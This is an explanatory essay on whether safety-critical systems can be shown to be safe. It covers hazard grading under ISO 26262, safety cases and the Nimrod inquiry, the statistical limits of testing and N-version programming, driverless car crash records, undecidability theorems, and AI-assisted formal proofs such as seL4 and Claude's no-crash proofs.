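ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, grades hazards partly by how likely drivers are to avoid the harm. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things. Severity runs from 1, for light or moderate injuries, to 3, for injuries likely to kill. Exposure runs from 1 to 4, depending on how often cars are in that situation. Controllability is 1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, 2 if at least 90 per cent could, and 3 if fewer could.

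The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a fault makes a car drift gently to one side on a motorway. A crash could kill, so severity is 3, and motorway driving is common, so exposure is 4. Nearly every driver would correct the drift, so controllability is 1. The total is 8, so the steering system needs to meet level B.

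With nobody driving, the controllability rating has no basis. The standard also considers whether other people could avoid harm, but a pedestrian can't steer the car, and passengers may have no controls. The cautious choice is to rate every such hazard 3 for controllability. The drift then scores 10 and moves up two levels, to D. Many hazards that had different grades would then have the same one, so the grades would be less useful for deciding where to focus effort.

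A second computer that corrects the drift, as a driver would, is a protective function, so the designer has to show how dependable it is instead of assuming its dependability in the rating. A car whose driver only supervises the computer is harder to rate. The driver may be able to correct the drift, but someone who has had nothing to do for an hour may react much more slowly than the attentive drivers on whom a figure of 99 per cent is based.

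### The safety case

Somebody then has to decide whether this analysis is enough. In a safety case, the developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Sojka teaches a common layout in which smaller claims support a main claim, and each smaller claim is supported by evidence and an argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) illustrates the reasoning with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of inductive argument, in which evidence supports a conclusion without proving it.

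For the train, the main claim might be that the doors are acceptably safe on a particular line. A smaller claim would be that they will not open in motion, and the fault tree and the relay's test records would support it. The argument has to show why that evidence is enough, and part of the reason is that the relay has its own speed sensor. A reviewer who finds only one sensor in the wiring diagram has refuted that claim, even if every test record is genuine.

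Gleirscher and Kugele distinguish arguments about the product, such as "the system is free of this hazard", from arguments about the process, such as "the developers complied with this standard". Process arguments are usually easier to support, since the developers can produce their own records. But compliance shows that a hazard is under control only if the standard deals with that hazard adequately.

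### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot air duct. The crew could not get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official finding that it cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case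 "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became form-filling. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

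The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling dated only from about 1989 and the aircraft had since aged and flown more demanding missions. As with Ariane 5's navigation software, success under one set of conditions was taken as evidence of safety under another.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. The design flaws were decades old, so he did not think the paperwork had created the danger. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he nevertheless argued that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people false confidence. Few of the engineers and crew at the Nimrods' home base knew that the Nimrod safety case existed.

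Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep using safety cases but rename them "risk cases", defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP", meaning as low as reasonably practicable, the British test. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A new name might discourage writers from assuming that the aircraft is safe, but they could still assume that the risks are under control. Having a capable person look for flaws in the argument would probably help more. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who found that projects too often lacked someone with the skills to do this.

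Haddon-Cave says in the UK Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* that the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. It set up a single regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator's rule, *RA 1205*, keeps the old name "safety case" and requires a robust one for every military aircraft system, on the grounds that a simple risk assessment cannot show how risks add up or affect one another.

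Habits have changed more slowly. In *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), the regulator complained that people had applied the term "safety case" inconsistently and that those managing the cases often still concentrated on equipment. A Military Aviation Authority notice adds that the authority's audits had found the development and use of safety cases poorly defined and understood. Nuclear power has had similar trouble, and the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommends that safety cases go back to being documents for the operators' own use instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

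The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can do harm, but it is not evidence that good ones prevent accidents. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the evidence for the method, examines how researchers could find out how well safety cases meet their intended needs, and under what circumstances. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly, because they give engineers a structure for thinking about risk.

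### Should engineers calculate the probability of an accident?

The fault tree for the train doors is a small example of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how often parts will fail and combine the estimates into the probability of an accident. Leveson wants engineers to stop relying on such figures. She argues in Communications of the ACM that most assessments count only random hardware failures and treat them as independent. Modern systems also contain software and people who make complicated decisions, and neither fails the way worn hardware does.

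Her 2003 paper adds that engineers who know about a dangerous design error should remove it instead of calculating how rarely it will cause an accident. At one English chemical plant, the programmers were told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls unchanged whenever a fault occurred. A signal reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst to a reactor and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. As programmed, the computer kept the flow low, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air, although no component had failed. If the designers had foreseen this, they could have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve, without calculating the probability of an accident.

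That argument is strongest when the repair is cheap. But a team that knows of forty dangerous scenarios and can afford to fix only ten this year has to rank them. Leveson accepts this, and says that subjective judgements of likelihood are usually good enough early in a project, when there is little data. Such a judgement is still an estimate of probability, though, and it is vaguer and harder for others to check than a numerical one. It can also be far off. Few people would guess, for example, that sharing a speed sensor could make an accident 900 times as likely.

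Leveson herself considers the method successful in commercial aviation, where engineers set reliability targets for each component so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's required failure rate. She thinks it works there partly because airliner designs change slowly, so engineers can learn from past accidents. When manufacturers introduced computerised controls and cockpits, she writes, accident rates rose on the aircraft that had them.

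The calculations are therefore most trustworthy for familiar hardware with a long record and least for new software. They can be useful for comparing two designs, because an error in a shared assumption may affect both similarly. The total is less reliable because it leaves out any cause the analyst did not list, so it would be a mistake for a safety case to give one journey in 91 million as the probability that the doors will open in motion.

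### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of analysis would be enough for some systems. After the Three Mile Island accident, he developed normal accident theory, which concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators may not understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, and that nobody should build it if those accidents would be catastrophic.

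He also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks. Engineers had installed zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 a piece of it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts much of Perrow's argument but considers his conclusion too pessimistic. According to the paper, the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, meaning backup equipment and extra protective devices. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary functions, or separate parts so that trouble in one does not spread. These measures often make a system simpler. Engineers can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every possible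 cause, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes it sink.

Dulac and colleagues use air traffic control as their main example of deliberate separation. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how one sector can affect another, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Other researchers had argued against Perrow by citing air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are fairly simple and loosely coupled, so their good record supports Perrow's theory. They add that the accident rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

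Calling an accident "inevitable" is also a weak claim without a rate. A plant with a constant rate of one accident in 10,000 years will almost certainly have one if it runs for long enough, but if it closes after forty years, the chance of an accident in that time is about 0.4 per cent. Whether that is too high depends on how bad the accident would be and what people would lose by not building the plant. Dulac and colleagues agree that engineers can inform such a decision but cannot settle it, because it is partly moral and political.

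Perrow's warning is hardest to answer for systems that engineers cannot easily simplify. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but the Space Shuttle they describe was far from that ideal. It had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, though some had backups. At any time, NASA also had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, and had failed in every attempt to fix it. In 2003 a piece of that foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

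## Can testing or operating experience show that a system is safe?

The space shuttle's safe landings before the loss of Columbia were weak evidence that falling foam was harmless, although each one seemed to show it. Statistically, about 110 flights without a loss to foam could rule out only a risk above roughly one in 37 per flight. The same limit applies to evidence from software testing and from a driverless car's record on the road.

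### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures an hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

An engineer who has watched T failure-free hours doesn't know λ, but can ask how high it could be before such a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent, the limit is where e^(−λT) = 0.05, so

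λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

If a system has run without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of hours it has run. After 3,000 hours, for example, the bound is one failure in 1,000 hours. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for separate trials, with the number of trials in place of the hours, so 110 shuttle flights give a bound of 3/110, or about one in 37.

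*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. A protective function in continuous use can meet level 4 only if dangerous failures occur less than once per 100 million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

Aviation regulators set a stricter target still: catastrophic failures should be so rare that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type. *Software Reliability and Dependability*, by Littlewood and Strigini, notes that engineers usually translate this as one failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/T rule, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand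 years to fly that many hours.

The target is not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a system that just met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. Their figures imply about 100 million flight hours for the fleet, a thirtieth of what the rule requires, so even a perfect record over the fleet's whole life would not show that the system met the target.

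In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long a laboratory test would take by calculating the average time to the first failure. They assumed a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times as strict as the aviation target.

| Copies of the system on test | Average time to the first failure |
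|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a convincing test would take longer than the table suggests.

### Systems that are easier to test

The limit is much less severe for a system that seldom has to act. A flight computer may read its sensors ten times a second, which gives it 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour mission. An emergency shutdown system may face one demand a year, and a simulator can present thousands of demands in a few weeks. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives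 one input a month. They add that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, so the real gain is smaller.

A tester can avoid statistics when a program has few enough possible inputs to try them all. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has about 134 million possible inputs, which the system could try in less than four hours with 32 cores. But adding one 32-bit number to the inputs would lengthen the job to about 1.8 million years.

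Faster computers have made much larger statistical tests possible since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, but they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the test results is correct. If that program misses one failure in a thousand demands, a billion more tests won't reveal the mistake. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. How much a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

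### Why fixing bugs does not escape the limit

Testers usually repair a program when it fails, which should make it more reliable. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to estimate that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target reliability, and that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

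The delay arises because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. A bug that causes a failure every hour will probably appear on the first day, while one that causes a failure every century will probably still be undetected when the project ends. Each bug therefore takes longer to find than the one before, and fixing it removes less risk. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, testers had needed to run the program for 22 times its average time between failures to establish that average. After 130 failures, they had needed 70 times the average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

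Extending the line also means assuming that bugs nobody has seen follow the pattern of the first six, and that no repair introduces a new fault. British nuclear regulators refuse to assume this in critical work. They treat a program as new after any change and require its reliability to be demonstrated again from the beginning.

Even that rule can be too lenient. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a reactor's protection software, which was allowed to miss at most one demand in 1,000. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup without software. The software had to handle 4,602 simulated demands in a row to show with 99 per cent confidence that it met the target.

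If the program fails on the thousandth demand and the engineers repair it, they could run the same test again. But a program that misses one demand in 1,000 will pass by luck about once in 100 attempts, so an owner who keeps repeating the test will eventually get a pass. Littlewood and Wright's method takes the earlier failure into account. It requires another 5,635 successes after a failure on the thousandth demand, 6,634 after a failure on the first, and 2,033 after a failure on the last.

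### Separately written programs

If one program cannot be tested enough, engineers might write three and take a majority vote, an approach called N-version programming. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together, which has a probability of about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

A few million tests of each version would be enough, because the 3 × 10⁻¹² figure could be calculated by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities instead of being tested directly.

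The multiplication assumes independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

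Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the middle point at the vertex of the angle. The students found the same parts of the problem hard. None had copied, and students from both universities made each shared mistake.

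If some inputs are harder than others, multiplying the versions' failure rates can underestimate how often they fail together, even if the programmers never influence one another. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure on one input in a million. But if the versions fail independently among the hard inputs, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is one input in 10,000 overall.

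Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The two had said that their result might not extend to other programs, and that voting could still help, though less than the theory predicted.

Later work supports both points. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of the possible groups had no failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A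 Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs gave a little under half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and less than a third when one model had written all the programs.

If a group of versions runs a million tests without failing, its designers can conclude only that it probably fails less than three times in a million. To claim more, they need to know how often the versions fail together, which is as hard to measure as the reliability of a single program. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then underestimate the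 system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

### Adding prior evidence

Before testing a program, engineers know who wrote it, how simple it is and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results.

In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 model, the prior is worth *b* hours of failure-free running. After *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

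P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = (*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)

For someone with no prior knowledge, *b* is zero, and a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. If a regulator wants even odds of a million hours without failure and the budget covers only 1,000 hours of testing, the engineers' prior knowledge has to be equivalent to the other 999,000 hours, so the test adds almost nothing to what they already believed.

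The prior therefore needs good evidence, and developers usually point to a sound development process. Suppose a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all ten projects so far. If we assume no prior knowledge of the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next project will succeed too. A one-in-twelve chance of falling short is far too high for a flight control system. The company could also seldom know that the first ten projects had succeeded, because it would face the same testing problem with each.

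Aviation regulators rely on the development process. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe the main software guideline of the time as demanding a very low failure probability, then accepting other, insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that software met that requirement. They admit that some people called this a caricature. The process may well produce excellent software. One analysis of American aviation records tentatively estimated that some airborne systems failed once every 10 million to 100 million hours, and these were systems whose failures had been serious enough to prompt official safety orders. But such estimates are possible only after the systems have carried passengers for years.

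Later Bayesian methods make better use of prior evidence by estimating the probability that a program has no faults. Engineers design and check a program carefully to remove every fault, so this work is more direct evidence of whether any faults remain than of whether the program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion. If an engineer is 90 per cent sure that a shutdown program has no faults, the engineer can be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fail, however long the plant runs.

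Testing can considerably raise the probability that a program is perfect, but only by ruling out faults that would have caused failures during the tests. If an imperfect version would fail on one demand in 1,000, then 5,000 successes reduce the probability that the program is imperfect from 10 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. If it would fail on only one demand in a million, the probability stays at almost 10 per cent after the same 5,000 successes.

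John Rushby and Bev Littlewood, who co-wrote the 1993 paper, applied this idea to a system with two different protection channels. One is complicated and may miss one demand in 1,000. The other is simple enough that its designers judge it to have only a one-in-1,000 chance of containing any fault. If both figures are right, the system misses at most one demand in a million. The figures can be multiplied because a program is either perfect or not, whatever the demand, so hard demands can't link them as they linked the students' failures. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that any engineer can do the arithmetic. The hard part is justifying the one-in-1,000 chance of a fault, and an assessor who is too optimistic about one channel may also be too optimistic about the other.

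Two experts with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same test. In the shutdown example, an assessor who starts only 50 per cent sure that the system has no faults would end with a 0.7 per cent chance of a fault, about nine times the first engineer's figure. In their work on language models, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues address this by using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of answers. The narrower the range, the more the conclusion depends on the tests rather than on the assessor's prior opinion.

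### What driverless cars have shown

Cars kill people far more often than airliners' computers do, so testing their safety takes less operating experience, but still an impractical amount. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how much driving it would take to show that automated cars were safe. About 1.09 people were dying on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/T rule, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the fleet's death rate was 20 per cent lower would require roughly 5 billion miles, which would take the same cars more than 200 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could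 not establish safety before the public started using the cars.

Commercial fleets have since grown far larger than a hundred cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

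A distance of 270 million miles is enough to show a large reduction in injury crashes. If comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 over that distance, and an 82 per cent reduction would leave about 194. Chance would usually change a count of that size by about 14 in either direction, which is much too little to explain the difference.

The comparison is a more likely source of error. Waymo did the analysis itself, and someone had to decide which human drivers were comparable. But even if the drivers chosen had crashed twice as often as a fair comparison group, Waymo's cars would still have had 64 per cent fewer injury crashes than the fair group. The record is strong evidence that the cars injured fewer people than human drivers would have on similar trips. Whether that is enough to call them safe depends on the threshold, such as the German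 requirement of a positive risk balance.

The same distance is barely enough to support any conclusion about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have none about one time in 20, so even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence that Waymo's cars were less deadly than the average driver.

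Waymo's record includes deaths if we count every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Nobody could reasonably blame the Waymo, but a comparison with human drivers has to count such crashes for both, because human drivers are also hit while stopped. The 95 per cent upper bound on the death rate rises to about 1.8 per 100 million miles with one death and 2.3 with two, both well above the human average.

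The injury figures are some evidence about deaths, since a car that avoids most crashes probably avoids many fatal ones. Driverless taxis also have no drunk drivers, who cause many deaths. But in the example above, human drivers would have about one death for every 370 injury crashes. If just three of Waymo's 194 crashes were fatal, its death rate would match theirs, and the injury statistics might not noticeably change.

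More driving would help well before it reached Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion miles, because that figure was for detecting a much smaller improvement. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by as much as they reduced injury crashes, there would be about two deaths in a billion miles, compared with about eleven for average drivers. A difference that large would almost certainly be clear. However, the comparison should be with deaths on the streets where Waymo operates, and the rate there may be quite different from the national average.

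### Updates and new conditions

Both calculations assume that the driver stayed the same over the 270 million miles. But companies update their cars' software, and an update can introduce faults as well as remove them. If Waymo had split those miles equally among ten successive versions, the latest would have driven only 27 million. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for that version would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human average.

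Treating every update as a new program, as the British nuclear industry does, is probably too strict for cars. Most of the software may be unchanged, and a company that has improved its cars nine times is likely to do so again. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can say how much of the old record to carry over. This matters less for injury crashes because they are common. In 27 million miles, human drivers in the example would have 108 injury crashes, and a version that had lost half of the fleet's advantage would stand out clearly, though a change that affected only deaths would not.

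The 3/T rule also assumes that future use will resemble the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but sometimes occurs in a new installation, the software will fail there despite a perfect record. In another case, developers told assessors that their program didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

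No car can meet the standard of identical conditions, because no two journeys are the same. A company can come closer by measuring crash rates separately for different conditions and weighting them by how often each condition will occur. Suppose a fleet that has driven only on dry roads moves to a city where 5 per cent of its miles are on snow. If it crashes 20 times as often on snow, its overall crash rate will nearly double. The company could predict this if it had data from snowy roads, but not from its record on dry roads, however long.

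### Many rare hazards

Suppose a fleet has 100 different faults, each of which causes one death per 10 billion miles. Together they cause one death per 100 million miles, which is about the rate for the average human driver. In 270 million miles, the fleet's engineers will probably see only two or three of the faults. Repairing those would reduce the risk by only 2 or 3 per cent, and the next fatal crash would almost certainly have a cause the engineers had never seen. If a single fault caused all the deaths, the first crash might reveal it, and repairing it could prevent any more.

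Littlewood and Strigini describe faults that each appear once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of a single machine would probably never encounter them, but with 10,000 copies in constant use, someone would encounter any given one about every six months. Crash statistics can measure the total risk in such a fleet without identifying the causes, but they take a long time to collect. In the meantime, a list of known and repaired hazards is a poor guide to the danger that remains.

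A large fleet helps less with hazards that affect every car at once, such as a faulty update or the loss of a service they all rely on. If such an event happens once every ten years on average, two years of driving will probably not include one, whether the fleet has a hundred cars or a hundred thousand. The American telephone network had a similar weakness. Its switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a software fault spread from switch to switch and disrupted long-distance calls across the country for about nine hours.

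## Can a mathematical proof guarantee that no harm occurs?

A proof covers every execution of a program, so it can rule out even a fault that would appear once in 5,000 years of running. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) shows how much testing a proof can replace, using the example of an aircraft computer with five processors that has to keep working when one breaks. To show by experiment that a single fault will almost never make the whole computer fail, engineers would have to deliberately introduce more than a million faults, which would take about 1.9 years at one a minute. If they prove that the design tolerates any one fault, they don't need the experiment.

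A formal proof establishes that a model of a system satisfies a specification, provided that certain assumptions are true. In the train door example, the model was the table of five steps, the specification was that the doors are closed whenever the train is moving, and one assumption was that nothing outside the table could change the variables. Engineers still have to measure how often a processor breaks, because a proof can't supply that number.

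Johnson and Butler warn that a proof may rest on false axioms or incomplete requirements, and that a faulty proof checker may accept a bad argument. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example of a valid proof of a false claim. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into formal mathematics the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system translated *x* as a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the false claim. Similarly, an engineer who accidentally assumed that a train was both moving and at rest could prove both that its doors never open and that they always open.

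### Why no checker can judge every program

Suppose a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether it will ever open the doors of a moving train. Someone could then take a program Q that has nothing to do with trains and write a new program that runs Q to the end and then opens the doors while the train is moving. The new program opens the doors if and only if Q stops, so the checker would reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this correctly for every Q, so the door checker can't exist.

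Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this argument to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "open".

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman found a similar limit for access rights in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They described a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell lists rights such as "read" or "write". Commands change the table, for example by letting the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. They called a starting table safe for a given right if no sequence of commands could add that right to a cell that lacked it. They proved that no algorithm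 can decide whether a table is safe for every table and set of commands. Their proof uses the table as the memory of an arbitrary computer program, with commands that add the right to a cell that lacked it only if the program stops.

The two theorems rule out a single method that gives a correct answer for every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe. The proof about the train doors took five short checks. A tool can also be useful even if it gives up on some programs. If it gives up on a door controller, the engineers can rewrite the controller more simply. Johnson and Butler recommend designing critical systems from the start so that engineers can prove things about them. Harrison and his colleagues found that their question becomes decidable if each command makes only one elementary change to the table, or if no command can create new users or files.

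A real computer also has a finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state the computer can reach. This helps little in practice because one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### From twenty person-years to a few weeks

In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as specified for every input. It has about 8,700 lines of code in the language C and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about two lines of verified C per person per working day. CompCert, a C compiler (a program that translates C into instructions for a processor), took less work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about three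 person-years and 42,000 lines.

Thomas Sewell and colleagues later proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011) that a program running on seL4 cannot change memory without the right to do so. Their proof answers one case of the kind of question that Harrison and colleagues had shown to be undecidable in general.

The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code were correct. It also does not cover the programs that run on top of seL4, so an autopilot could steer a drone into a hillside even if seL4 itself worked exactly as specified.

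AI has since made proofs take far less work. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to verify parts of 123 open-source software libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which run software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Claude proved for 239 of these test programs that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

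The proofs cover only the parts of a library that the test programs call, so a fault in another function could remain. They also concern only crashes, so a library that gave wrong answers, such as an image library that turned every picture upside down, could pass. The researchers modelled each program as running alone on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux operating system. Most people run these libraries on other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions and might introduce a new fault.

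Other teams soon worked on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a whole Linux program compiled for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers and servers. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app as it runs on the type of processor found in most phones, without having to modify the code first.

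### What people still have to trust

Some AI-written proofs are too long for anyone to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that length for Anthropic's, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion lines. But Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nobody needs to read them, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the AI can then try again.

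People still have to read what the proofs assume. In the Signal work, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, so people have about 250 times less to read. That is still a lot of text to search for a subtle mistake, and a mistake there could make the proofs meaningless even though they remain valid.

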